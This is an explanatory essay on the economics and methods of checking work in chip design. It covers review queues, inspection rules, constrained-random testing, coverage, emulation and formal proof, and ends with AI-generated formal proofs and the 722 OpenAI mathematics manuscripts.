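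Suppose 30% of designs reach the team with a defect, review cannot reduce that share below 2%, and κ is 1, so each hour of review removes about 63% of the findable defects that remain. The team has 40 hours a week, and each defect that escapes review later takes the team 30 hours to repair. Resubmitted designs count as arrivals in the table.

| Designs a week | Hours per check | Share that escape | Escapes a week | Checking hours a week | Checking and repair hours a week |
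|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 2.5% | 0.2 | 32 | 38 |
| 12 | 3 | 3.4% | 0.4 | 36 | 48 |
| 24 | 1.5 | 8.2% | 2.0 | 36 | 95 |

Tripling the number of designs produces ten times as many escaped defects. In the last two rows, the work exceeds 40 hours because the repairs come back to the same team, although the schedule seems to fit in every row. The overload shows up only weeks later, when the defects are found.

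The rejection rate, the usual warning sign, can also mislead. The team rejects about 27% of designs with four-hour checks and about 22% with 90-minute checks, so a manager who watched only that rate might conclude that the generator had improved. Naito makes the related point that institutions respond to the errors they detect and get no signal from the ones they miss.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers behave this way. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were on average less likely to be valid. A promotion may change other things about an examiner's work, and examining patents differs from checking chips, so the research supports the direction of the effect but not the numbers in the table.

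Repairs also arrive irregularly, which lengthens the queue even when the average task gets shorter. Bartolucci and Vivo call this the variance wedge. They use a standard formula from queueing theory that calculates waiting time by multiplying how close the team is to capacity, how much the tasks vary, and how long the average task takes. Suppose a task takes people four hours on average by hand, with a standard deviation of two hours. If an AI system drafts the work instead, reviewing a draft takes 90 minutes, but one draft in 20 later needs 30 hours of repair, so the average is three hours.

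If five tasks arrive in a 40-hour week, switching to AI drafts raises the average wait before anyone starts a task from 2.5 hours to 5.2, even though each task takes less time on average. If 9.5 tasks arrive, the switch cuts the wait from 47.5 hours to 21. The saved hours outweigh the delays from occasional long repairs only when the team is busy. At 12 tasks a week, manual work would take 48 hours, and the team could keep up only by using AI drafts for more than two-thirds of its tasks.

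Bartolucci and Vivo derive these effects mathematically and do not measure them. They treat the reviewers as a single pool and assume a team chooses between manual and AI work before seeing the task, whereas a real team could keep the risky tasks for people. But their condition for AI to relieve an overloaded team is hard to dispute. Review and expected repair together have to take less time than doing the work by hand, regardless of drafting speed.

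### When a check is worth its cost

A project that cannot check everything needs a rule for deciding what to check. Let p be the chance that a design has a defect, d the chance that the check finds it, L the loss if it gets through and c the cost of the check. The expected loss is pL without the check and c + p(1 − d)L with it, so the check is worthwhile when p × d × L is greater than c. If fixing the defect costs something even when the check finds it, L is the extra loss from finding it late.

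The statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed a version of this rule for incoming factory parts in 1986. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) explains that, under Deming's rule, a company should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is higher than the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one, and none if it is lower. Deming's version assumes that inspection always finds the defect.

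The rule also shows how long a check should last. In the example above, the fourth hour of checking cuts the share of escapes from 3.4% to 2.5%. If an escape takes 30 hours to repair, that hour saves about 16 minutes, so the team should stop earlier. If an escape forces a $10 million respin, the same hour is worth about $88,000. A chip team may therefore reasonably keep checking long after a team that can repair its product quickly would have stopped.

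L, the loss from a defect, is usually the hardest number to estimate. Baudin points out that most of it is damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to put a figure on. The loss also grows the later someone finds the defect. A bad part may disrupt assembly, send a finished product back for dismantling, or harm a customer.

Deming's rule to inspect either every item or none depends on the process staying the same. Papadakis tested the rule on manufacturing cases and writes that it assumes the factory monitors the process continuously and keeps out batches made while the process was out of control. Companies in these cases saved money by inspecting everything when the rule required it. Deming hoped that better processes would eventually make inspection unnecessary, but in several cases they did not, even over a long period.

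A design generator rarely meets that condition. Its defect rate may change with each new version or unfamiliar kind of design, so past results are a poor guide to p. Designs also differ in risk, so a team can apply the rule to each one separately. The team also has reason to check some designs that the rule doesn't select for checking, to see whether its estimate of p is still right.

The rule has to change when there are too few checkers. An hour spent on one design is then an hour taken from another, so a check costs more than the checker's wage. Even if every design in the queue is worth checking, the team should start with those that offer the largest expected saving per hour of checking. A one-hour check that saves $5,000 on average should come before a ten-hour check that saves $20,000. Hall, Young and colleagues (2008), working for the chip maker ON Semiconductor, proposed a method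 of this kind for factory inspections. It divides a fixed inspection budget among manufacturing steps based on how well each inspection detects problems, how often it takes place and how much yield is lost when a problem is missed.

Bartolucci and Vivo show that a longer queue further raises the level of risk at which an item is worth reviewing, because each hour spent on one item delays every item behind it. A sensible reviewer then lets more low-risk and medium-risk work through unchecked and spends less time on the rest. This is the right response if the reviewer's risk estimates are accurate, but they are least likely to be accurate just after a company adopts a new generator, when the queue is also likely to grow.

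### The economics of scarce checking

In the working paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply this problem to the whole economy. They argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, people's capacity to check it will limit economic growth. By their definition, checking includes deciding whether a result is what people wanted, as well as whether it meets a specification.

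In their basic model, a firm gives a task to AI when the AI costs less than a human wage, and the AI's cost falls as computing power grows. Checking the result costs w × t/S, where w is an expert's wage, t is the time it takes to learn whether the result is right, and S is the expert's stock of experience. The firm can afford a check only if it costs less than a budget B. If w is $100 an hour, S is 2 and B is $1,000, the firm can check tasks whose results become clear within 20 hours. Doubling either the budget or the experience raises this limit to 40 hours, but adding computing power does not raise it. As computing gets cheaper, more tasks become cheap enough to automate but remain too expensive to check.

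Catalini and colleagues expect firms to automate many of these tasks anyway, because other people bear part of the loss when something goes wrong. In their model, a firm keeps spending on checking until another dollar would reduce its own losses by less than a dollar. Suppose a $2,000 check would prevent an expected loss of $10,000, but the firm would pay only a tenth of that loss. The check would save the firm only $1,000, so the firm skips it, even though everyone together would be $8,000 better off with it. The researchers therefore recommend liability rules and insurance, which make firms pay for more of the damage. According to MIT Sloan, Catalini thinks this kind of incentive is more realistic than trying to limit AI to assisting people, because competition pushes firms to deploy it.

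Catalini and colleagues also predict that the supply of good checkers will shrink. People learn to judge work by doing it, so if AI takes over routine tasks, fewer juniors will gain the experience to check work later. In the simplest version of the model, the long-run stock of experience is proportional to the time people spend on routine work plus deliberate practice. If that total halves, the stock also halves and every check costs twice as much. Experts may speed up the decline, because their corrections become training data for the systems that replace them. As evidence, the paper cites falling employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, but this does not measure how well the next generation will check.

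The model's results depend heavily on several assumptions. The basic version takes the wage and the checking budget as fixed, so it leaves out the ordinary response to a shortage, in which higher pay attracts more checkers and encourages firms to invent cheaper checks. Later extensions let wages and budgets change, but the paper only sketches most of them. The formula also multiplies the wage by the whole time until the outcome is known, as if the expert did nothing else in the meantime. Catalini and colleagues argue that this is justified because the expert remains responsible for the outcome throughout. That may be fair for an investment that takes years to succeed or fail, but an engineer waiting for first silicon works on other things, so the formula would overstate the cost of that check.

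A more basic objection is to the model's definition of checking. Once someone measures and codifies a check, such as a software test, the model treats it as production work that machines can do. Human checking is then, by definition, the part that nobody has automated, so it is hardly surprising that computing power cannot supply it. Most of the simulation and proof that chip engineers rely on would count as production, so the model cannot show whether checking a chip will take more or less effort in future.

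Other economists reach different conclusions about which tasks will stay scarce. Pascual Restrepo, whose work Catalini and colleagues discuss, expects machines eventually to do every task that limits growth, so that output grows with computing power. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and by less than 0.53% once he allows for tasks that are hard for machines to learn because success has no objective measure. Catalini and colleagues regard much the same tasks as hard to check, but they expect AI to take on many of them anyway. Their disagreement with Acemoglu is largely about whether firms will hand over work they cannot judge.

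## Simulation, coverage and emulation

Chip companies add most of their checking capacity by buying computer time, which lets them simulate more tests of their RTL on more machines. Zheng and colleagues describe simulation as still the dominant way to verify chips.

In a directed test, an engineer writes out one sequence of inputs and the expected outputs, so the number of tests grows only as fast as engineers can write them. In constrained-random testing, the engineer describes the legal inputs, and a program generates as many tests as the machines can run.

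### Inside a constrained-random testbench

A testbench is code that supplies a design's inputs in simulation and checks its outputs. Suppose the design under test is a small memory unit that queues writes before storing them. A read must return the latest value written to its address, even if that write is still in the queue.

The engineer starts with constraints, the rules that inputs must obey. For example, no request may arrive while the unit is signalling that its queue is full. A stimulus generator picks random requests that obey the constraints. The same starting number, called a seed, always makes the generator produce the same requests, so engineers can repeat any test exactly. A driver turns each request into values on the unit's input wires, and the simulator calculates how the unit responds.

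A monitor records every request and response on the wires. It passes the requests to the reference model, which here can be little more than a table of the latest value written to each address. The scoreboard compares the unit's response to each read with the model's and reports an error if they differ. A coverage collector records which situations have occurred, such as a read arriving while only one write was waiting.

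Engineers test whole processors in the same way. Ibex is a small open-source processor core used in OpenTitan, an open-source security chip project. According to Ibex's *Verification*, a generator developed by Google writes random programs, and the testbench loads them into a simulated memory for the core to run. The testbench also varies the memory's delays and injects memory errors, interrupts and debugging requests, as Ibex's *Verification Overview* explains. The reference model is Spike, which simulates the instruction set but not the core's internal circuitry. CHIPS Alliance's *Verification* describes a similar comparison for another open-source processor.

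A reference model can be unable to reproduce some of the design's behavior. Comparing the Ibex core's record of register writes with that of the Spike reference model after a run does not work when an external interrupt arrives, because Spike cannot reproduce it. For such tests, Ibex's developers compared only the final register values, which could miss an error that later instructions overwrite. They also maintain their own version of Spike that can run alongside the core.

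Teams rerun all their tests as the design changes, usually overnight, and call this a regression. OpenTitan's published method is to run each random test with 100 new seeds a night, a number its engineers admit is arbitrary. If a bug appears in one in 1,000 runs, a single night has about a 10% chance of exposing it, and 30 nights about 95%.

### Steering random tests towards a bug

Suppose the memory unit fails only when a read has the same 32-bit address as the write before it. If the generator picks both addresses uniformly, they match on average once in 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) tests. At 10,000 tests a second, the team would wait an average of five days to see the bug, and would need about 15 days to be 95% sure of seeing it. If a constraint draws both addresses from a pool of 16, they match on average once in 16 tests, and 47 tests are enough for 95% confidence.

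The saving depends on the engineer's suspicion that matching addresses cause bugs, and drawing addresses from a small pool can hide other bugs. For example, tests would almost never expose a bug that appears when two addresses differ only in their top bit, because a random pool of 16 is very unlikely to contain such a pair. Engineers therefore mix the two methods. If one test in ten uses the pool and the rest pick addresses uniformly, a match still occurs about once in 160 tests.

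The probabilities of rare conditions also multiply. If the bug requires matching addresses (one try in 16), a nearly full queue (one in 100) and an interrupt in the same cycle (one in 1,000), it appears about once in 1.6 million tries, which takes under three minutes at 10,000 tests a second. One more condition that occurs once in 1,000 tries raises the wait to 44 hours. This test speed is generous because it assumes a small block and many machines.

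In Semiconductor Engineering's *Verification Tools Straining To Keep Up*, Arturo Salz of Synopsys compared constrained-random testing to a robotic pool cleaner, which passes over the middle far more often than the corners but eventually covers the whole pool. He thinks the method works for individual blocks, but that using it on a whole system is like trying to sweep the Pacific.

### What coverage measures

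A team that generates millions of random tests needs to know what they have exercised. *Measurable Verification Methodology for Highly Configurable IP Cores* likens random testing without such a measure to shooting in the dark. Engineers use three main kinds of coverage:

- **Code coverage** is the share of the RTL's lines, branches and other structures that the tests have exercised. The simulator measures it automatically.
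- **Functional coverage** is the share of a list of situations that have occurred. Engineers write the list from the specification, and often include combinations, called crosses. For example, crossing two types of request with five levels of queue gives ten situations.
- **Assertion coverage** is the share of assertions that the tests have triggered. An assertion is a rule that the simulator checks as the design runs, such as "a read of an address with a waiting write returns the waiting value". If no test ever reads such an address, the rule never fails, but it has not checked anything either.

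Ibex's *Coverage Plan* shows what a functional coverage list contains. Some of the situations it lists follow from the instruction set and apply to any processor that implements it. Others depend on how Ibex works internally, such as the reasons its pipeline can stall and the combinations in which they occur.

The bug in the memory unit shows what each measure can miss. Suppose the designer forgot to write the code that searches the queue for a matching address. The tests can then run every existing line without producing a match, and code coverage reaches 100%. Functional coverage reveals the gap only if somebody listed a matching read as a situation to test, and assertion coverage only if somebody wrote the rule. An engineer who misread the specification the same way the designer did would not list the situation or write the rule.

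The coverage collector records that a situation occurred whether or not the scoreboard compares the result, so a covered situation may still be unchecked. *Navigating the Functional Coverage Black Hole*, a conference paper on coverage modelling, therefore recommends planning the checks together with the coverage. It also warns that every coverage item takes effort to define, reach and analyse.

### Why the last few percent take longest

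Suppose a coverage list has 1,000 equally likely situations, and each test produces one of them at random. The team needs about 2,300 tests to cover 90% of the list, 4,600 to cover 99%, and an average of about 7,500 to cover all of it. The last ten situations take nearly 40% of the tests. In practice, the situations left at the end are also the rarest. If each of the last ten occurs once in a million tests, seeing them all takes an average of about 2.9 million tests.

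In *Verification Stages*, Ibex's developers call random generation "very inefficient" at exploring the large crosses they defined for the core's memory protection, which controls the parts of memory a program may read, write or execute. Some random settings leave the core with almost nothing it may execute, so it gets the same error on one instruction after another until the test times out. The developers plan to look for more efficient strategies and to use mathematical proof as well.

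People often take longer than machines at this stage. For each situation the tests have not reached, an engineer has to work out whether it can occur, then change the constraints, write a directed test or record a waiver, which is a documented reason for leaving it out. If a list has 10,000 situations and each investigation takes two hours, the last 2% takes one engineer 400 hours, or ten working weeks.

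The percentage also depends on how the team calculates it. Suppose the team has hit every situation in nine lists of ten situations each, and half of the situations in a cross of 10,000. The average coverage across the ten lists is 95%, but the team has hit only about 50% of all situations. Ibex's developers use the average for their 90% target because a few very large crosses would otherwise dominate the total. That is reasonable, but it means a team can report 90% while many combinations remain untested.

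### What sign-off on coverage shows

Sign-off is the formal decision that a design has been checked enough. Chattar (2020) described sign-off at the chip designer Arm, where the targets were 95% for line, branch and toggle coverage (toggle coverage records whether signals have switched between 0 and 1). Engineers also had to explain everything left uncovered, and the full regression had to pass. OpenTitan requires reviewers to examine the specification, code, test plan and waivers before a block is signed off. If a later test of the whole chip reveals a bug, the block goes back into development.

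Some blocks reach this point much sooner than others. OpenTitan's *HMAC Checklist*, for a unit that authenticates messages, marks the final-stage regression as done, while Ibex's published checklist lists the same regression and 100% coverage as not started. Even a finished checklist would not cover every version of Ibex, because the core has so many configuration options that its developers verify only selected configurations.

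Full coverage at sign-off is good evidence that the team carried out its plan, but weaker evidence that the chip works, because the plan may have left out an important situation. Silicon Talks DV's *Coverage closure isn’t done when the number hits 100%* (2026), a blog post by a verification engineer, describes projects that taped out with 100% functional coverage and came back with bugs that were predictable in hindsight. It attributes the bugs to coverage lists that left out the important questions. The post is one engineer's recollection and doesn't count the projects, but the method clearly permits this kind of failure.

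Surveys give broader but less direct evidence. In Siemens' *2024 Wilson Research Group FPGA functional verification trend report* (2024), 87% of FPGA projects reported significant bugs escaping into production, and Verification Academy reports that such escapes had risen by 2026. FPGA teams can often load a correction after shipping, so they have less reason to check thoroughly than teams whose chips cannot be changed. The published summaries do not relate escapes to each project's coverage, so they cannot show how often fully covered designs fail.

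### Failures where blocks meet

Two blocks can each pass all their own tests and still fail when connected. For example, a processor may be designed to receive memory responses in the order it sent the requests, while the memory controller returns whichever response is ready first. The processor's testbench always delivers responses in order, because the processor team wrote that assumption into its constraints. The controller's scoreboard accepts responses in any order. Both teams can reach full coverage, but once the blocks are connected, the processor may attach data to the wrong request.

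According to Verification Academy, different teams own and validate such assumptions separately, or nobody writes them down until engineers start up the first chips. If the processor team writes "answers arrive in order" as an assertion and keeps it active when simulating the whole chip, the simulator will report the first answer that arrives out of order. OpenTitan's engineers reuse assertions from their proof work in simulation wherever they can. But an assertion can catch a violation only if somebody noticed the assumption and a test causes the violation.

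Tests of a whole chip are often simple. At chip level, OpenTitan mainly runs short C programs on the processor to confirm that the blocks are connected correctly, because engineers have already tested each block thoroughly. They can also replace the processor with a traffic generator for more intensive tests.

The number of interactions makes thorough testing impractical. Chris Mueth of Keysight told Semiconductor Engineering that one block might have 1,500 items in its specification, many of them interdependent. Checking every pair of items would take more than 1.1 million tests, even before combining the block with another. Salz says teams that cannot check a block in every setting often wait until the whole system is ready. He considers this a mistake because a bug inside a block is harder to find from the system level.

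### Emulation and FPGA prototypes

Interactions among hardware, firmware and operating systems may appear only after the chip has run real software for several seconds, and simulation is too slow to reach that point. In one regression report from OpenTitan, a simple program took 6.5 minutes to simulate 2.9 milliseconds of the chip's operation, and a longer test took 2.8 hours to simulate 54 milliseconds. The simulated chip ran about 130,000 to 180,000 times slower than the real one would. At those speeds, simulating ten seconds would take between 16 and 21 days. Larger chips generally take longer, because the simulator has more logic to calculate in each cycle.

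An emulator is a machine built from many specialised processors or programmable chips, which engineers configure to behave like the design. It is faster than simulation because its parts model different pieces of the design at the same time. An FPGA prototype puts the design's logic directly into ordinary FPGAs. The table compares these methods for a chip with a 100 MHz clock. The simulation figures come from the OpenTitan report, and the emulator and prototype speeds are rough typical values that vary greatly with the design.

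| Method | Clock cycles a second | Time for ten seconds of chip operation | What engineers can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-chip simulation | 540–740 | 16–21 days | Every signal, though recording them slows the run |
| Emulation | About 1 million | 17 minutes | Most signals, usually for a limited stretch of time |
| FPGA prototype | 10–50 million | 20–100 seconds | Mainly signals chosen in advance |
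| Finished chip | 100 million | 10 seconds | Outputs and built-in debugging circuits |

Emulators and FPGA prototypes are faster than simulation, but they are more expensive and make it harder to see signals inside the design. A large emulator can cost millions of dollars, so projects often have to share one, and preparing a big design to run on it can take hours. Prototype boards are much cheaper, but a large chip has to be split across several FPGAs, and the connections between them slow it down. Engineers may have to rebuild the prototype to see a signal they did not select in advance. They often find a failure on the faster hardware and then try to reproduce it in simulation, where they can see every signal.

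Emulation also checks less per cycle. A detailed reference model running on an ordinary computer may not keep up with an emulator, so engineers often rely on the software under test to report failures. Real software uses a chip in ordinary ways, and may run for billions of cycles without producing a rare combination of conditions that a constrained-random test produces in seconds. Emulation therefore supplements block-level testing rather than replacing it.

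Virtual prototypes, software models of a whole system, allow testing even earlier. Salz puts their speed at three to four gigahertz, far faster than any emulator, with some loss of timing accuracy. His figure matches the clock speed of an ordinary computer, but simulated software will usually run more slowly because each simulated instruction takes several real ones. These models do not contain the RTL, so testing on them can find mistakes in the architecture but not in its implementation.

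### Debugging the failures

Faster testing produces more failures for people to explain. Suppose a nightly regression runs 200 tests with 100 seeds each, and 1% of the 20,000 runs fail, leaving engineers 200 failures to sort in the morning. If these come from ten distinct bugs and each takes half a day to trace, one night of computing has produced a week's work for one engineer. Doubling the runs would double the failures, but the extra runs would usually reveal fewer new bugs than the first 20,000 did.

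To trace a failure, an engineer reruns the test with the same seed, records the signals, and works backwards from the first visible error to its cause. The fault may be in the testbench itself. After fixing it, the team has to run the regression again. In a later OpenTitan report, a test that had passed all five runs passed only four. Its longest run took 2.7 hours, so an engineer investigating the failure might wait that long for each attempt.

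OpenTitan's engineers say that stress tests, which exercise many features at once, find more bugs than simpler tests but are harder to debug, partly because the scoreboard that checks the results may not yet handle every combination. They begin with tight constraints and loosen them gradually. One Ibex test, which combines errors, interrupts and debugging requests, fails with many random seeds and passes with others.

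In a post on the 2022 survey, Foster reported that verification engineers on IC/ASIC projects spent more time debugging than on any other activity. He added that debugging varies so much between projects that past schedules are a poor guide to future ones. SemiWiki's summary of the same survey contradicts Foster, giving 47% for test planning and 13% for debugging. The labels were probably swapped, in which case debugging took 47%. For FPGA projects, Siemens (2015) put debugging at about 37% of verification engineers' time in 2012 and reported that it had increased by 16% by 2014.

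Better checking can shorten the search for a bug's cause. Davidmann (2025), in a presentation for Synopsys, recommends comparing a processor with its reference model after every instruction, so that the testbench reports a bug immediately instead of at the end of the run. Synopsys sells a tool for this, but the reasoning is sound, because an engineer may otherwise have to search through everything between an error at instruction 1,000 and its first visible effect at instruction 1,000,000.

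Teams can also run fewer redundant tests. Salz suggests running the tests that target the latest change and skipping those that closely resemble earlier ones. According to Verification Academy, debugging, writing testbenches and analysing coverage are among the leading uses of AI in verification.

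## Replacing tests with proof

Simulation only samples what a design can do, however fast the simulator runs. Formal verification proves mathematically that a design meets a stated property for every input, so nobody has to run random tests of that property or sort through their failures. The three main methods are equivalence checking, model checking and interactive theorem proving, which differ in how much human input they need and how large a design they can handle.

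### Comparing two circuits

An equivalence checker takes two descriptions of a circuit and either reports that they always behave the same or gives an input on which they differ. Chip companies use it mainly to compare RTL with the netlist that a synthesis tool made from it.

Consider a selector with three one-bit inputs, a, b and s. It outputs a when s is 1 and b when s is 0. A designer might describe it as

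f = (s AND a) OR ((NOT s) AND b)

and a synthesis tool might build it as

g = b XOR (s AND (a XOR b))

where XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ. The checker feeds the same a, b and s to both circuits and joins their outputs with one more XOR gate. Engineers call the joined circuit a miter. Its output, d = f XOR g, is 1 exactly when the two circuits disagree, so they are equivalent if no input makes d equal to 1.

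The checker passes this question to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logic formula. Each gate's output gets its own variable, and each gate becomes a few short conditions called clauses. For example, the gate p = s AND a becomes "p is false or s is true", "p is false or a is true", and "p is true or s is false or a is false". The whole miter has 11 variables and 27 clauses, including one that requires d to be 1.

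The solver might start with s = 0. The clauses then force both f and g to equal b, so d is 0, which contradicts the requirement that d be 1. If s = 1, f equals a, and g equals b XOR (a XOR b), which is also a, so d is 0 again. No input makes d equal 1, so the circuits are equivalent. The solver has examined two cases instead of eight. A 64-bit version of the selector has 129 inputs, but the solver can treat each bit separately and needs about 128 cases instead of 2^129.

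Suppose the synthesis tool had wrongly used an OR gate instead of the inner XOR. The solver would find that f is 1 and g is 0 when all three inputs are 1, and an engineer could replay that case in a simulator.

A real netlist may have millions of gates and also stores data. The checker avoids reasoning about long stretches of time by pairing each register in the RTL with its counterpart in the netlist and comparing only the logic between registers. It runs random inputs through both circuits to find internal signals there that seem to agree, then proves each pair equal and merges them, which keeps the individual proofs small.

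This stops working when the two circuits share few internal signals, as with two 32-bit multipliers that add up their partial results in different orders. A general SAT solver may run for days on such a pair without an answer. Tools therefore use special algebraic methods for arithmetic, or check the synthesis one step at a time. A synthesis tool that moves registers to speed up the circuit also breaks the pairing. *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (Chen, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to use AI to solve hard SAT problems from verification more efficiently.

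### Why nobody reads the netlist

Synthesis tools produce millions of gates that no person ever reads. Companies accept this because the RTL specifies exactly what the netlist must do, and a program checks that the two match. If a new synthesis tool works ten times faster, the company needs more computer time for checking but no additional reviewers.

Companies also often use a checker that doesn't share code with the synthesis tool. If one program did both jobs and misread a line of RTL, it would make the same mistake twice, which engineers call a common-mode error, and the check would pass.

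No program can prove that RTL matches the English document it was written from, so people have to check it, which is the bottleneck. A generator that turns English into RTL creates far more work for people than an equally fast generator that turns RTL into gates, because a program can compare the gates with the RTL. Engineers can reduce this work by writing parts of the English specification as formal properties, which a program can then check.

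### Model checking

A model checker takes a design, a property such as "the unit never grants two requests at once", and assumptions about the inputs. It may prove that the property always holds or find a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that leads from reset to a violation. It may also run out of time or memory and give no answer.

The simplest method is to explore every state the design can reach. The tool starts from the reset state, finds every state that the design can enter in one clock cycle, then in two, and continues until no new states appear. For a three-bit counter that counts from 0 to 5 and then returns to 0, the tool finds six states. None of them is 7, which proves that the counter never reaches 7.

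Each additional stored bit can double the number of states, and Zheng and colleagues name this state explosion as a main limit on formal methods. Modern tools describe large sets of states with formulas instead of listing them, which helps with many designs but not all.

Another approach is to copy the design's logic once per cycle for, say, 50 cycles, connect the copies, and use a SAT solver to search for a violation. This finds many bugs quickly but cannot find any that take more than 50 cycles to appear.

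Induction removes that limit. The tool shows that the property holds at reset, and that if it holds in one cycle it also holds in the next. For the counter, the second step fails at first, because the value 6 satisfies "not 7" and the next value would be 7. The counter never reaches 6, but the property doesn't rule it out. The stronger property "at most 5" rules out 6 and passes, because values from 0 to 4 lead to values from 1 to 5, and 5 leads to 0. Properties that hold in every reachable state are called invariants, and finding one strong enough is often the hard part of a proof. Induction can also immediately expose the overflow of the 64-bit counter described earlier, which a simulation starting from zero would never reach in practice.

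Engineers therefore use model checking mostly on single blocks, especially control logic and the interfaces between blocks, and often replace large memories with small stand-ins. The proof then depends on assumptions about the block's surroundings, such as the order in which memory responses arrive, and engineers have to prove those assumptions too.

### The Pentium flaw and Intel's response

Arithmetic units have precise specifications, but they have too many inputs to test. The faulty division table in Intel's 1994 Pentium is an example.

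The Pentium divided much as people do long division, but in base 4 and with digits from −2 to 2. At each step it multiplied the remainder by four to get V, then used the leading bits of V and of the divisor, D, to look up the next digit. It then subtracted that digit times D from V to get the new remainder. Since digits can be negative, later digits can correct a rough guess, as long as the remainder never exceeds two-thirds of D in magnitude. V therefore lies between −8/3 D and 8/3 D. The digit 2 is safe when V is between 4/3 D and 8/3 D, because subtracting 2D brings the remainder back within the limit.

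Five table entries near the upper end of that range should have held 2 but held 0. When a division used one of them, the chip subtracted nothing and was left with a remainder of almost 8/3 D, four times the limit, and later digits could not correct the error. For example, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 is about 1.33382, but the flawed chips gave 1.33374. The mathematician Thomas Nicely found the fault while doing calculations with prime numbers.

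Intel estimated that about one in nine billion random divisions would give a wrong result. A simulator running 1,000 divisions a second would have taken an average of 104 days to find an error. A finished Pentium could do nine billion divisions in about an hour and a half, but checking the results would have required a reliable source of correct answers.

A proof by induction covers every division at once. For each table entry that a division can reach, it has to show that a remainder within the limit before the step is still within it afterwards. A computer could check all 2,048 entries in moments and would find the five bad ones. A full proof would also have to cover rounding and the form in which the chip stored remainders, which takes much more work.

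Intel expanded its use of formal verification in the following years. Roope Kaivola and colleagues at Intel reported in 2009 that they had made it the main way of checking the part of the Core i7 processor that carries out its elementary operations, and had dropped coverage-driven testing of that part. Their method, symbolic simulation, runs a circuit with variables in place of numbers, so its outputs are formulas that a tool can compare with the specification. The project took about 20 person-years.

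This is good evidence that proof can replace testing for an arithmetic unit, although it comes from the team that did the work. The conditions were favourable because addition has an exact definition, an international standard fixes the results of floating-point division to the last bit, and the team could build on years of earlier Intel proofs.

### What the seL4 proof took

In interactive theorem proving, a person defines the design and states a theorem about it in a formal language, then guides a program called a proof assistant through the proof. A small checker inside the assistant accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Because the person can supply ideas that an automatic search would not find, the method can handle designs that a model checker cannot, but it is limited by the human effort it requires.

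The best-known measure of that effort comes from seL4, an operating system kernel, the central program that controls access to a computer's hardware. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that they had proved its 8,700 lines of C code match a formal specification of what the kernel should do. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C.

Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took 11, and the total was about 20 including research and building proof tools. The team expected another similar kernel to need about six person-years of proof. Testing had found 16 faults in the code, and the proof work found another 144.

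Changing the kernel also meant changing the proof. One new feature altered less than 5% of the code, but updating the proof took about a person-year because the feature affected many other parts of the kernel. A company whose generator rewrote a design every week could not use hand-written proofs if each rewrite took that much work.

### Proofs written by AI systems

AI systems have begun to take over this work, so far most visibly in mathematics. Many of them write proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker plays the same role as the one described above. Translating ordinary mathematics into such a language is called formalisation, or autoformalisation when an AI system does it.

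Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, describes how quickly formalisation advanced during 2026. In May, Meta claimed to have formalised 26 textbooks, but the result was full of errors. In early September, Anthropic announced that a group of its AI agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code. Experts concluded that the formalisation worked. On 9 November, Anthropic's researchers reported that the same job could be done in 30 hours.

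Also in November, the startup Axiom Math announced a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups. The original proof covers tens of thousands of pages, and no person had fully understood it. Axiom says it found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers, all of which human review had missed. By 10 November there was a formal proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Harald Helfgott had claimed this result in 2013, in an argument that eventually ran to more than 500 pages.

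These times are very short compared with the seL4 effort, but the tasks differ. Fermat's Last Theorem already had an accepted proof and fits in one sentence, so experts could confirm that the formal statement was right without reading 13 million lines. The seL4 team had to write its own specification and find its own invariants. Textbooks fall in between, because each contains many definitions and theorems, and any of them can be formalized incorrectly even if every proof passes.

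According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), OpenAI released ten new results in the same period, each with a formal proof, in a 249-page document published on 1 August. Scientific American reported that experts found two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean could not have caught this, because it checks whether a theorem follows from its assumptions and cannot establish who had the idea first.

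In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* quotes the company as saying that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. Checking took about a fifth as long as producing the solution, whereas in the seL4 project the proof took five times as long as the code.

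### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts at once. They came from an evaluation in which the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and they fall into 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took an average of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time.

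Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, while Quanta Magazine reports that about a third of the results did. The two figures may count different things. OpenAI warned that some of the results without formal proofs could contain errors and promised to add more formal proofs over time.

The rest need human readers. At one working week per manuscript, one expert would need more than 14 years to read all 722. In February, OpenAI had already written in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of a smaller set of proofs was hard to establish without expert review.

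OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing the collection, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two other manuscripts relied on. OpenAI revised another 14 to repair proofs, correct claims and clarify assumptions. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the collection, but the share with faults could be much higher, because few specialists had had time to read anything closely.

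Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field and found seven relevant. Only one of those had a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut was overwhelmed by the list of summaries alone, which was about 40 pages long. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. That would have let readers spend their limited time on results a machine had already checked.

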